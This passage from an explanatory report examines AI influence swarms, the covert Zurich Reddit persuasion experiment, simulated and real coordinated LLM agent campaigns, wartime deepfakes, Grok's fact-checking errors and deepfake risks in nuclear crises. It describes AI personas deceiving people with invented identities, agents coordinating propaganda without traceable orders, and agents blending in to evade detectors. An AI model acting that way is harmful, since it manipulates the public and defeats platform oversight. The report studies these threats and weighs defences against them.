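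Swarms could also harass politicians, journalists or dissidents with abuse tailored to each target. The target may leave public life before anyone establishes that the abuse is orchestrated. This route is probably the most plausible, because the operator needs to reach only one person and doesn't have to change anybody's political views.

In the most extreme version of the forecast, swarms spread doubt about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices until the public accepts emergency measures, such as postponing an election or rejecting certified results. Romania cancelled an election over suspected manipulation, but not because a swarm had turned the public against the electoral authorities.

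Schroeder and colleagues call these routes "conditional claims", which depend partly on whether platforms keep rewarding coordinated messages and engagement. The researchers are more confident about other parts of the scenario.

| Step | How Schroeder and colleagues treat it |
|---|---|
| Language models change people's beliefs | Documented in laboratory settings |
| Deepfakes and fabricated news outlets appear in political campaigns | Documented |
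| Propagandists use LLM grooming | Apparently in use already |
| Users retreat to private groups as trust falls | Under way, with mixed effects |
| One operator runs thousands of adaptive personas | Projected |
| Fake consensus shifts opinion and harassment silences critics | Conditional |
| Doubt about institutions makes emergency measures acceptable | Conditional |

The documented steps mostly concern what AI can produce and who can use it. The claim that swarms would reach enough people, convince them and change what they do is still a forecast.

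### Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter

A swarm would have to be more effective than the Internet Research Agency, the Russian propaganda outfit, was on Twitter in 2016 to affect an election. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American users before and after the campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds.

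They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

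Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's policy views, polarisation or votes. They estimated that the posts lowered the vote for Trump among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Because only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, even a gain of 0.78 points among users would be less than 0.2 points across the electorate, compared with Trump's winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin.

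The study by Eady and colleagues was not a randomised experiment, and it didn't cover other platforms or the hacking of Democratic Party emails. They also note that a foreign campaign can succeed through the domestic reaction it provokes. Years of argument over whether Russia had decided the election may have damaged trust more than the posts did.

### Would more personas help?

Schroeder and colleagues think the Russian operation shows the limits of human labour. Staff must be paid, work at a human pace and can try only a limited number of approaches, whereas AI can add personas and make new attempts at little extra cost. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper about Africa, offers some evidence that AI increases output. It cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment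 detected no loss of credibility.

Sceptics such as Simon and Altay would reply that attention is the scarce resource. The Twitter data support them, because 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts that appeared in users' feeds. Most of the other accounts had almost no audience, so thousands more like them would have achieved little.

Testing messages uses up attention too. In an A/B test, an operator shows two versions of a message to similar audiences and compares the response. Suppose 1% of viewers share one version and 1.1% share the other. The operator needs about 163,000 views of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 2% share the better version, about 2,300 views of each are enough. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms running millions of small tests if they have sufficient feedback, but a network with few readers won't get it. Shares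 and likes also don't predict votes well.

A swarm with little direct reach might still find an audience by joining communities that already have one, or by fooling people who pass on what they see. In the UN telecommunication agency's Africa region, only 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. But in their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues point out that those who are online include many of the journalists, politicians and religious leaders who shape national debate. If they mistake a fake consensus for public opinion, it could reach everyone else through radio and conversation, where online corrections may not follow. Low direct reach is therefore less reassuring, although nobody has measured how often a fake consensus spreads this way.

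### The secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI personas on people who didn't know they were in a study. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider.

The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a system in which AI models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts then posted it, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment, so the accounts had far more human oversight than a swarm would.

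The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three types of reply:

| Reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, tailored to the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI, trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human baseline | 3% |

Tailoring made almost no difference, as in the large British study of chatbot persuasion. The gap between AI and humans is large, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed only the 478 that users hadn't later deleted. Excluding the deleted posts can't explain the whole gap, because the reported rates imply about 70 deltas, or nearly 7% of all 1,061 posts even if the deleted ones earned none. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* also criticises the lack of controls for bots, trolls and the forum's reward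 system.

A delta is also weak evidence of lasting persuasion. The forum's users have asked to hear opposing arguments, and they can award a delta for a good point without changing their minds for long or voting differently.

The accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The most important test for the swarm forecast would have been to compare replies with and without an invented identity. The experiment didn't do this, so it can't show whether the personas or the arguments persuaded people.

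When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. But Pursuit reports that the ethics board had approved values-based arguments and that the team added personalisation without asking.

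The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, saying that it yielded important insights and carried minimal risk. Reddit then announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Researchers could study the same question with consent by setting up a forum, telling its members that some accounts may be AI, and varying how many are. This disclosure would make members more suspicious than people are on Reddit, but the researchers could follow up with them to see whether their opinions had really changed.

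The Zurich team wrote that no forum user had said they suspected AI wrote the comments. But Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users, according to a 404 Media report that Administrata reposted as *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

### Simulated swarms

Researchers can study coordination without deceiving anyone by filling an artificial social network with AI agents. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated version of Twitter with 50 agents. Ten were operators instructed to promote a candidate and a hashtag, and 40 played ordinary users based on real Twitter profiles.

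In runs where the operators knew only their goal, 82% of their re-shares went to other operators' posts. This rose to 96% when they also knew who their teammates were, and was 94% when they held regular planning sessions and followed a strategy based on their most common suggestions. AI agents may therefore coordinate well without a chain of orders that investigators could trace.

Planning also raised ordinary users' average re-shares of an operator's post from 0.75 to 1.19, but it didn't increase comments or make the audience more varied. The ordinary users were AI agents too, and operators made up a fifth of the network, a far larger share than an attacker could expect on a major platform. The simulation is therefore useful evidence of how AI agents work together, but it provides little evidence of whether people would believe them.

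Larger simulations have the same limitation. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) reports consistent results with 500 agents. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulates campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, but the beliefs that change are variables the researchers set up.

The operators in Orlando and colleagues' simulation were also easy to tell apart from the other agents. The similarity between their posts was about 0.9 on a scale where 1 means the same content, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary agents. Their re-shares also overlapped about three times as much as those of ordinary agents. However, nobody had told the operators to hide, and a swarm that met the *Science* definition would vary its content more.

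### Agent campaigns found in 2026

The closest thing to a swarm outside the laboratory came to light in September 2026, when The New York Times, as summarised by The Jerusalem Post, reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used Chinese open-source models to run thousands of fake accounts. Hundreds of AI agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

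These campaigns had several features of a swarm, including coordination across platforms with little human involvement. It is less clear whether the personas kept long-term memories or adapted to the people they met. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the Times investigation, describes the campaigns as crude. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, so outsiders can't easily check how independently the agents acted.

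One of the companies involved was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents posted both for and against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before an election. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents had little success boosting engagement. He described the project as defensive research and denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns, so he has a reason to play down the project's effect.

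In October, Schroeder, Lutscher and their co-authors still saw "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. This is compatible with the Times report if the campaigns the newspaper found were early, limited versions of such swarms. The researchers expect mixed operations to come first, with people providing local knowledge, credibility and strategy while AI provides volume, translation and personas. AI may be starting to take on strategy too, since DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

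### Defences and their costs

Schroeder and colleagues' first proposal is that platforms continuously monitor for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Platforms would not have to decide which opinions are true. But people in genuine movements also share slogans and post at the same time. TikTok, for example, attributed most of the pro-Georgescu accounts it examined in Romania to real volunteers.

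Even an accurate detector could flag mostly real people, because they greatly outnumber the fakes. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 belong to swarms, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of genuine users. It would flag 90,000 fakes and 999,000 real people. For nine in ten flagged accounts to be fake, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine user in 10,000. Platforms therefore shouldn't suspend accounts just because a detector flagged them. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. But a public accusation could discredit a real activist before the company corrects its mistake.

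Platforms may be reluctant to look for fake accounts, since these inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour mandatory monitoring with outside audits, and suggest removing non-compliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. They acknowledge that a government could use such powers against platforms it dislikes. Their proposed "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies, is safer in this respect because it would publish evidence of campaigns but have no power to remove anything.

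Proof of personhood would require users to show they are human, for example with a cryptographic credential. It would make large swarms more expensive, but millions of people lack identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously, checking them again periodically and charging a symbolic fee. At $1 a month each, 1,000 personas would cost $12,000 a year and 100,000 would cost $1.2 million. That might stop a small fraudster, but many governments could afford it. Attackers could also hijack or rent verified accounts.

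Users could instead choose an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. This leaves the decision with them, but a swarm could abuse the reporting system to get its opponents labelled. Frequent warnings might also make it easier to dismiss any critic as a bot, which would be a new kind of liar's dividend.

Researchers can use simulations to test detectors before real attackers do, at little risk to the public. But these tests can create false confidence, because a detector that catches the agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation, which resembled one another, might miss agents designed to blend in.

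Schroeder and colleagues are most wary of defensive AI agents that would post clearly labelled counter-messages. A government could use these agents to drown out dissent, so they demand independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. Even with those safeguards, such agents are hard to justify until someone shows that swarms change opinions on a large scale.

Acting against companies that sell fake accounts and manipulation services would put fewer genuine users at risk. IntelEye's purchase of 10,000 accounts shows that an operator may depend on such sellers even when AI does the posting. This approach would work less well against states that can create their own accounts.

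## Fabricated images and speeches in wartime

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, a video appeared online in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Hackers also ran a summary of the fake speech along the bottom of the screen on the news channel Ukraine 24, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022).

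The deepfake failed almost at once, partly because it was badly made and Ukrainians had been told to expect it. It showed Zelensky's head stuck crudely on a pale, motionless body, and Fortune (2022) reported that Ukrainians ridiculed it. In *Purported Deepfake of Ukrainian President Zelensky Aired on Television Station Website*, Hendrix (2022) notes that a Ukrainian communications centre had warned soldiers and civilians in early March not to believe any video of Zelensky announcing a surrender. Zelensky quickly dismissed the video as a "childish provocation".

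Nobody can tell whether the fake failed mainly because of its poor quality, the warning or the denial. Better software has since made convincing fakes possible. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, had told Fortune not to assume that later fakes would be so badly made. A warning and a quick denial can still work, but only if people trust the leader and can hear the message. The claim of surrender was also unusually easy to check, because soldiers could ask their officers. Most fakes in the wars of 2025 and 2026 showed distant explosions or lost aircraft, which few viewers could check for themselves.

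### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India launched missile strikes on Pakistan on 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The two nuclear-armed states fought for about 100 hours.

On the second day, a video seemed to show Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a press conference he had given in December 2024. The voice was almost certainly AI-generated. By then News18 Bangla had broadcast part of the clip, and the Times of India and two other newspapers had reported the admission as fact. They later took down or rewrote their stories.

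The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025) shows that at least one X account flagged the clip as altered on the day it appeared. *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) fully debunked it at 1:15 the next afternoon. A day is fast for a fact-checker, but the conflict lasted only about four days. According to RNZ (2025), Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the video was one of the most convincing deepfakes she had seen, and she believed it had succeeded in hurting Pakistani morale and inflating India's victory. The second effect is easier to believe, because the clip spread across thousands of Indian accounts and Indian newsrooms repeated it. It is not known how many Pakistanis believed the clip.

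The most viewed AI fake in Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, was an image of Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins. One post of it drew 9.6 million views on X and had no Community Note (a correction written by other users) when the study came out. Only 73 of the 437 misleading X posts in the study (17%) had a note. A flight-simulator clip of Pakistani jets being shot down got 2.2 million views. Pakistani accounts also posted video game footage, and they spread AI-made pictures of an Indian pilot in captivity.

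Some of the worst errors didn't involve AI. Several Indian outlets used a photograph of a 2023 naval drill to report an attack on the port of Karachi, and a government minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared it. Other outlets reported that Indian forces had taken Islamabad. Some people knowingly spread falsehoods. The Jaipur Dialogues, an account with over 460,000 followers, urged people to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false".

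### Israel and Iran, June 2025

The fakes reached much larger audiences the following month, when Israel attacked Iran and the two countries fought for 12 days. The three most viewed fake videos in the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* had over 100 million views combined. An AI-generated image of dozens of missiles falling on Tel Aviv had 27 million views. A flight simulator clip of an Israeli F-35 fighter being shot down had 21.1 million views on TikTok, which removed it only after the BBC asked about it.

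Iranian state media shared fake footage of strikes and an AI image of a downed F-35. The Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, posted an AI-generated video titled "Doomsday in Tel Aviv", according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). Full Fact's *Israel-Iran misinformation is circulating online* showed that the same video had been online since at least 28 May, two weeks before the war. AI fakes can be recycled like any other footage, and fact-checkers can sometimes expose them by finding an earlier copy.

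The Israeli side made similar mistakes. The Israeli military posted old footage of missile barrages, and X users added a correction. IWPR reported that major Israeli broadcasters aired old videos, AI-generated material and, in one case, flight-simulator footage presented as the bombing of Iran. Its reporting covers both this war and the one that began in February 2026.

Many of the accounts involved had no visible link to either government. One called Daily Iran Military, which some people mistook for an official source, doubled its followers on X to 1.4 million in under a week.

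### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel, the Gulf states and American bases. In two weeks, The New York Times found more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war (Thompson, 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*).

One fake video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper in flames drew tens of millions of views, according to the BBC. It was believable because Iran was attacking Dubai at the time. Full Fact debunked an image of the burning tower on 2 March, two days into the war, according to a footnote in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026).

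Iran hit the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain on the first day, and real videos showed the strikes. The next day, the Tehran Times posted a fake satellite photograph that exaggerated the damage. Google's watermark detector identified it as made with a Google AI tool, and three parked vehicles were in exactly the same places as in a genuine image from February 2025.

Forged satellite pictures are a particular problem because analysts use real ones to check governments' claims. During the war, the satellite company Planet Labs extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*. Anyone who needed a new Planet Labs image to disprove a fake might have had to wait two weeks.

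Iranian officials also made false claims that people then illustrated with AI. The Revolutionary Guards said that four missiles had hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and AI images of the ship on fire spread widely. Euronews (2026) reported that the US military denied the hit on 1 March and said the missiles hadn't come close. The Guards also claimed 650 American casualties in two days, while the US military put the number killed at six.

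Photographs that had passed through reputable agencies took the longest to correct. An Iranian agency called SalamPix supplied pictures to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them to others. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) describe in *Fact check* how AI-generated images reached the Dutch broadcaster RTL, Der Spiegel and their own employer, Deutsche Welle. One showed a gunman supposedly firing on protesters in Tehran on 8 January. Newsrooms discovered the problem only in March, when the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs as a precaution. Editors usually trust an agency's pictures, so they did not treat these images with the suspicion they might have given an anonymous post.

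Much of the rest was probably motivated by money. X's head of product said that 99% of the accounts spreading such AI videos were trying to earn payments for views. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher in Australia, called viral AI content "basically a money printer", but he estimated that X pays only $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. Ten million such views would bring in about $100, which is little for one video but may be worthwhile for someone who automates hundreds.

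### How much of it was AI?

Researchers have counted AI fakes in several ways, with very different results. For the June 2025 war, *Ballistic Fakes*, a study by the Israel Internet Association (ISOC-IL), analysed 592 fact-checks by 50 organisations. About a fifth concerned AI-generated material, while 71% concerned genuine material with a false caption or context, according to Iran International's *Disinformation during June war favored Tehran, Israeli think tank says* (2025). The categories overlap.

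EDMO counts the fact-checks its members publish each month on all subjects. EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025) and *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) show that AI's share of fact-checks doubled between the two wars. The highest share comes from The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare*, which covers one Indian newsroom's checks during the first weeks of the 2026 war.

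| Period | Counted by | Fact-checks counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | ISOC-IL | 592 on the war | about 20% |
| June 2025 | EDMO | 1,502 on all subjects | 10% |
| March 2026 | EDMO | 1,690 on all subjects | 20% |
| March 2026 | The Quint | its own on the war | nearly 50% |

Khan and colleagues found that recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides of the fighting between India and Pakistan, but they gave no percentages. None of these counts includes a separate figure for video games.

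AI fakes clearly became more common, but fact-checkers choose what to check and may favour striking AI videos over dull old photographs. The shares also measure checks, not audience size. In June 2025, real footage with a false caption was still more than three times as common as AI in the war's fact-checks. This supports the sceptics' view that old methods work well enough, though that argument had become weaker by March 2026.

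### Asking Grok

Many people tried to check war footage by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, which anyone on X can tag in a reply. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) collected about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict from 12 to 15 June. Nearly half dealt with misinformation and verification.

An AI-generated video that supposedly showed a wrecked Tel Aviv airport reached 6.8 million views. The man who posted it challenged others to check it with Grok, and Grok's reply to him was that it was probably fabricated. Users asked again hundreds of times and got different answers, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies wrongly identified the video as showing damage at Tel Aviv airport, and some others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its appearance,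 and its accuracy improved, although it still sometimes called the footage real.

This suggests that Grok based its answers about the video mostly on what others had written about it. That works once a person has checked the video, but not in the first hours, when people most need an answer. Even accurate news could lead Grok to a wrong answer, as when it cited real reports of Iranian strikes on Tel Aviv as evidence that a fake video of collapsing buildings was real.

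Nine months later Grok was still making such mistakes, and it also rejected genuine footage. After a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, Grok wrongly said that real video of the destruction came from Pakistan or Afghanistan. It also mistook a 2024 missile strike in Lebanon for a Spanish festival, according to EDMO. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes a clip of an Israeli strike in Gaza that pro-government accounts presented as Iranian strikes on Israel and Grok identified as recent footage from Tehran. These are examples that fact-checkers noticed, so they don't show how often Grok was wrong in 2026.

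### Real deaths dismissed as fake

Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths at the Minab school, at least 110 of them children. When Iran's foreign minister posted an authentic photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that because Iran had long dismissed evidence of its own violence, bereaved Iranian families now had to prove that their children were dead.

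Fakes can also discredit the true stories they are meant to support. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as evidence of the government's massacre of protesters in January. The killings were real, but photographing them had been dangerous, and guards searched phones at checkpoints. Alimardani and Rigot think the exposed fake helped the government argue that all the evidence was suspect.

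Leaders can have trouble proving that they are alive. In March 2026, many people claimed that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that genuine videos of him were AI-made. EDMO listed this among the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU that month. The quick denial that worked for Zelensky becomes less useful if people won't believe a real video of their leader.

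These cases show that people now routinely dismiss genuine evidence from wars as fake, but not how many others believe them. In the American experiments on the liar's dividend, politicians' denials mostly failed when the evidence was on video, but someone watching footage from a foreign war usually has less information to judge it by.

### From a fake to a security harm

**Pressure on leaders.** Khan and colleagues conclude that false stories pressed Indian and Pakistani decision-makers into "increasingly rigid postures". *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* (Khan, 2025), by one of the same researchers, argues that the propaganda was strategic and that mainstream newsrooms enabled it. The spread of the propaganda is well documented, but its effect on leaders is not. Khan and colleagues' study doesn't identify a decision that changed, or include polling or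 official records that would show such pressure. Many of the fakes also announced victories, and a public that thinks its side has won might demand more attacks or might let its leaders stop.

Alimardani and Rigot describe confusion and panic in Tehran in June 2025, when Israel told residents to evacuate and AI-generated emergency alerts circulated alongside the official messages. This is the clearest way a fake could put people in physical danger, since someone who ignores a real warning may die. But Israel's warnings were vague or came in the middle of the night, during an internet blackout, and many Iranians distrusted both governments, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of AI.

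**Market moves.** In peacetime, in May 2023, US share prices dipped briefly after a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online. The BBC, EDMO and Khan and colleagues studied posts and fact-checks, not prices, so their work doesn't show whether any wartime fake moved a market.

Mistaken reports of losses in wartime are well documented. Examples include Indian newspapers' reports that two JF-17s had been lost and Iran's claim to have hit an aircraft carrier. The harm is less certain. A navy knows whether its own carrier is burning, so such a fake mainly misleads the public and perhaps the side that fired the missiles.

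**Denial of atrocities.** The denials over Minab and the January massacres clearly happened, and they directly hurt survivors and bereaved families. It is harder to establish whether they have also prevented a prosecution or weakened foreign pressure on a government.

### Has a fake changed a military decision?

None of these investigations identifies a military decision that depended on an AI fabrication. This is only weak reassurance, because they tracked what the public saw rather than what commanders read. Armed forces also have radar, pilots' reports and their own satellites, which should keep most viral videos from misleading them.

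Armed forces are probably most vulnerable to fakes when judging damage they have caused far away. A commander may have no one near a radar station to confirm that a strike destroyed it. If the country has few satellites and commercial images arrive two weeks late, a forged picture could persuade its officers that the target was gone, or that they needed to strike again. A false admission by an enemy spokesman could mislead them in the same way. Fakes that imitate a leader's orders or a nuclear warning are more dangerous.

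To prove that a fake changed a decision, an investigator would need to show that it reached the decision-makers in time and that they would have acted differently without it. The evidence would be in operations logs, intelligence assessments and messages between officers, most of which governments keep secret for decades. It might come out sooner through a leak, a memoir or an inquiry into a disaster, such as an attack on the wrong target. Even then, a government might hide that it had been fooled, or falsely blame a deepfake for its own terrible mistake. Investigators might never think to look for a fake that only delayed a ceasefire by a day.

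## Deceiving leaders during a nuclear crisis

Only a few people decide whether a country uses its nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president can legally order a nuclear strike, even a first strike, without consulting anyone. Someone trying to start a nuclear war by deception might therefore need to fool only a few people, perhaps for a few minutes, though those people are well informed and have large staffs.

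### From a forgery to a launch order

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an article in *Foreign Affairs* by a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how this could happen. The scenario runs roughly as follows:

1. Two nuclear-armed states are already in a crisis.
2. A fabricated order, speech or image appears, such as a video of one leader announcing an attack.
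3. It reaches the other leader directly, or through the media and advisers.
4. Something real but ambiguous happens, such as a missile test, and the fake makes it look like the start of the attack.
5. The leader has only minutes to decide, and the checks fail or come too late.
6. The leader orders a strike, or puts forces on alert in a way that alarms the other side.

False information could reach leaders through several channels during a nuclear crisis. When the American early warning system detects a possible attack, officials look for confirmation in satellite data, social media and foreign news. President Trump also sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Leaders would have little time to check what they see, because a US intercontinental missile can reach its target within half an hour and nobody can recall it. American and Russian forces are both ready to launch as soon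 as they detect incoming missiles.

A fake that is unconvincing by itself can still make a leader more likely to believe a false alarm. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack tonight, and then a sensor reports one. If the sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet nights, the chance that the attack is real is about 9%. If a forged speech had already raised the leader's estimate to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would imply a chance of about 50%. A second, independent sensor of the same quality that detected nothing would lower the 50% to about 1%, provided its reading arrived in time.

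*How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Herb Lin, a former member of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' security board, argues that fakes burden analysts with a flood of plausible false leads, each of which they must treat as possibly meaningful. This extra work could delay a correct assessment even if nobody believed any particular fake. Lin also claims that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. That claim goes well beyond the public record, which contains no nuclear decision known to have depended on a fake.

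Dumbacher also worries that AI inside a warning system could hallucinate an attack. No nuclear attacks have occurred since 1945, so engineers would have to train such a system on missile tests and synthetic data. In 1983 a Soviet system falsely reported an American strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A hallucinated attack would be a similar error, unless an adversary had caused it by feeding the system false data.

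A false claim can also raise the risk of nuclear war even if nobody believes it. In October 2022 Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises Polina Sinovets's argument that Russia used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance a possible nuclear strike of its own, while it was trying to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops from southern Kherson. *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* (Bunn, 2022) noted that the allegation was widely dismissed. But Western governments could be sure it was false and still not know why Russia was making it. CSIS's *Six Days in October* treats the episode as a nuclear crisis marked by uncertainty about what the adversary intended.

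### A fake threat and two impostors

The closest precedent for a leader responding to a fabricated nuclear threat did not involve AI. On 20 December 2016, a website called AWD News published a fake story whose headline quoted the Israeli defence minister as saying Israel would destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent troops to Syria. Three days later, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a nuclear state too", as IBTimes UK's *Pakistan defence minister issues nuclear threat against Israel* reported.

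The story was easy to check. It attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the defence ministry in May. Israel's defence ministry tweeted on 24 December that he had never said it, according to TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news*. Asif had time to check and the forgery was poor, but he or his staff failed to check it, so better technology would hardly have mattered. However, sending a tweet is much less serious than giving a military order, and the two countries were not in a crisis with each other, so the episode is weak evidence of what Pakistan would have done before moving any weapons.

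In September 2024 someone impersonated Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister, on a video call with Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The approach began with an email to Cardin's office. KSTP's *Sophistication of AI-backed operation targeting senator points to future of deepfake schemes* quotes a Senate security notice saying the caller looked and sounded as Kuleba had in past meetings. Cardin and his staff grew suspicious when the caller pressed him with politically charged questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. He ended the call and reported it to the State Department, which told him it was a deepfake, according to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*.

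Cardin said in a statement carried by Bloomberg Government's *Cardin Target of Deepfake Impersonating Top Ukraine Official* (2024) that the deception had become clear "immediately". The Senate notice suggests that it took longer and that the caller's odd behaviour gave him away, rather than any flaw in the picture or voice. A more patient impostor might have gone undetected for longer.

The third case was an impersonation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio. In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name marco.rubio@state.gov and used AI to imitate him. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*. The department sent the cable on 3 July to warn every embassy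 and consulate (Fortune, 2025).

A Signal message from Rubio was plausible. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* notes that the national security adviser had recently used Signal for a group chat in which officials shared information about strikes on Yemen, and had accidentally added a journalist. When senior officials do business on ordinary apps, impostors can reach them without breaching official channels.

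All three fakes eventually failed, which is somewhat reassuring. But the correction to the Israeli story came four days after publication, and the warning about Rubio's impostor came more than two weeks after the account appeared. Only Cardin caught the fake within the time a missile takes to arrive. There may also be other cases that went undetected or were never made public.

### What wargames have tested

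Researchers can't run a real nuclear crisis, so they ask experts to take part in simulated ones. Two well-known games explore related questions, but neither directly tests the effect of fabricated information.

In the International Crisis War Game, people with nuclear and cyber expertise play members of a national security cabinet for three hours. The researchers vary parts of the scenario to see how cyberattacks on nuclear command and communications affect what the teams do with their weapons. *Wargames as Data* (2023) explains that the players face no live opponent and their decisions can't change the course of the game. This makes teams easy to compare but removes much of the back-and-forth of a real crisis. The game is more useful for studying damaged communications than for studying lies.

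*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 experts in a game about a fictional US–China crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The experts, who had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the military or government, worked in 48 teams to recommend a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options and did not test whether a forged video would change anyone's decision.

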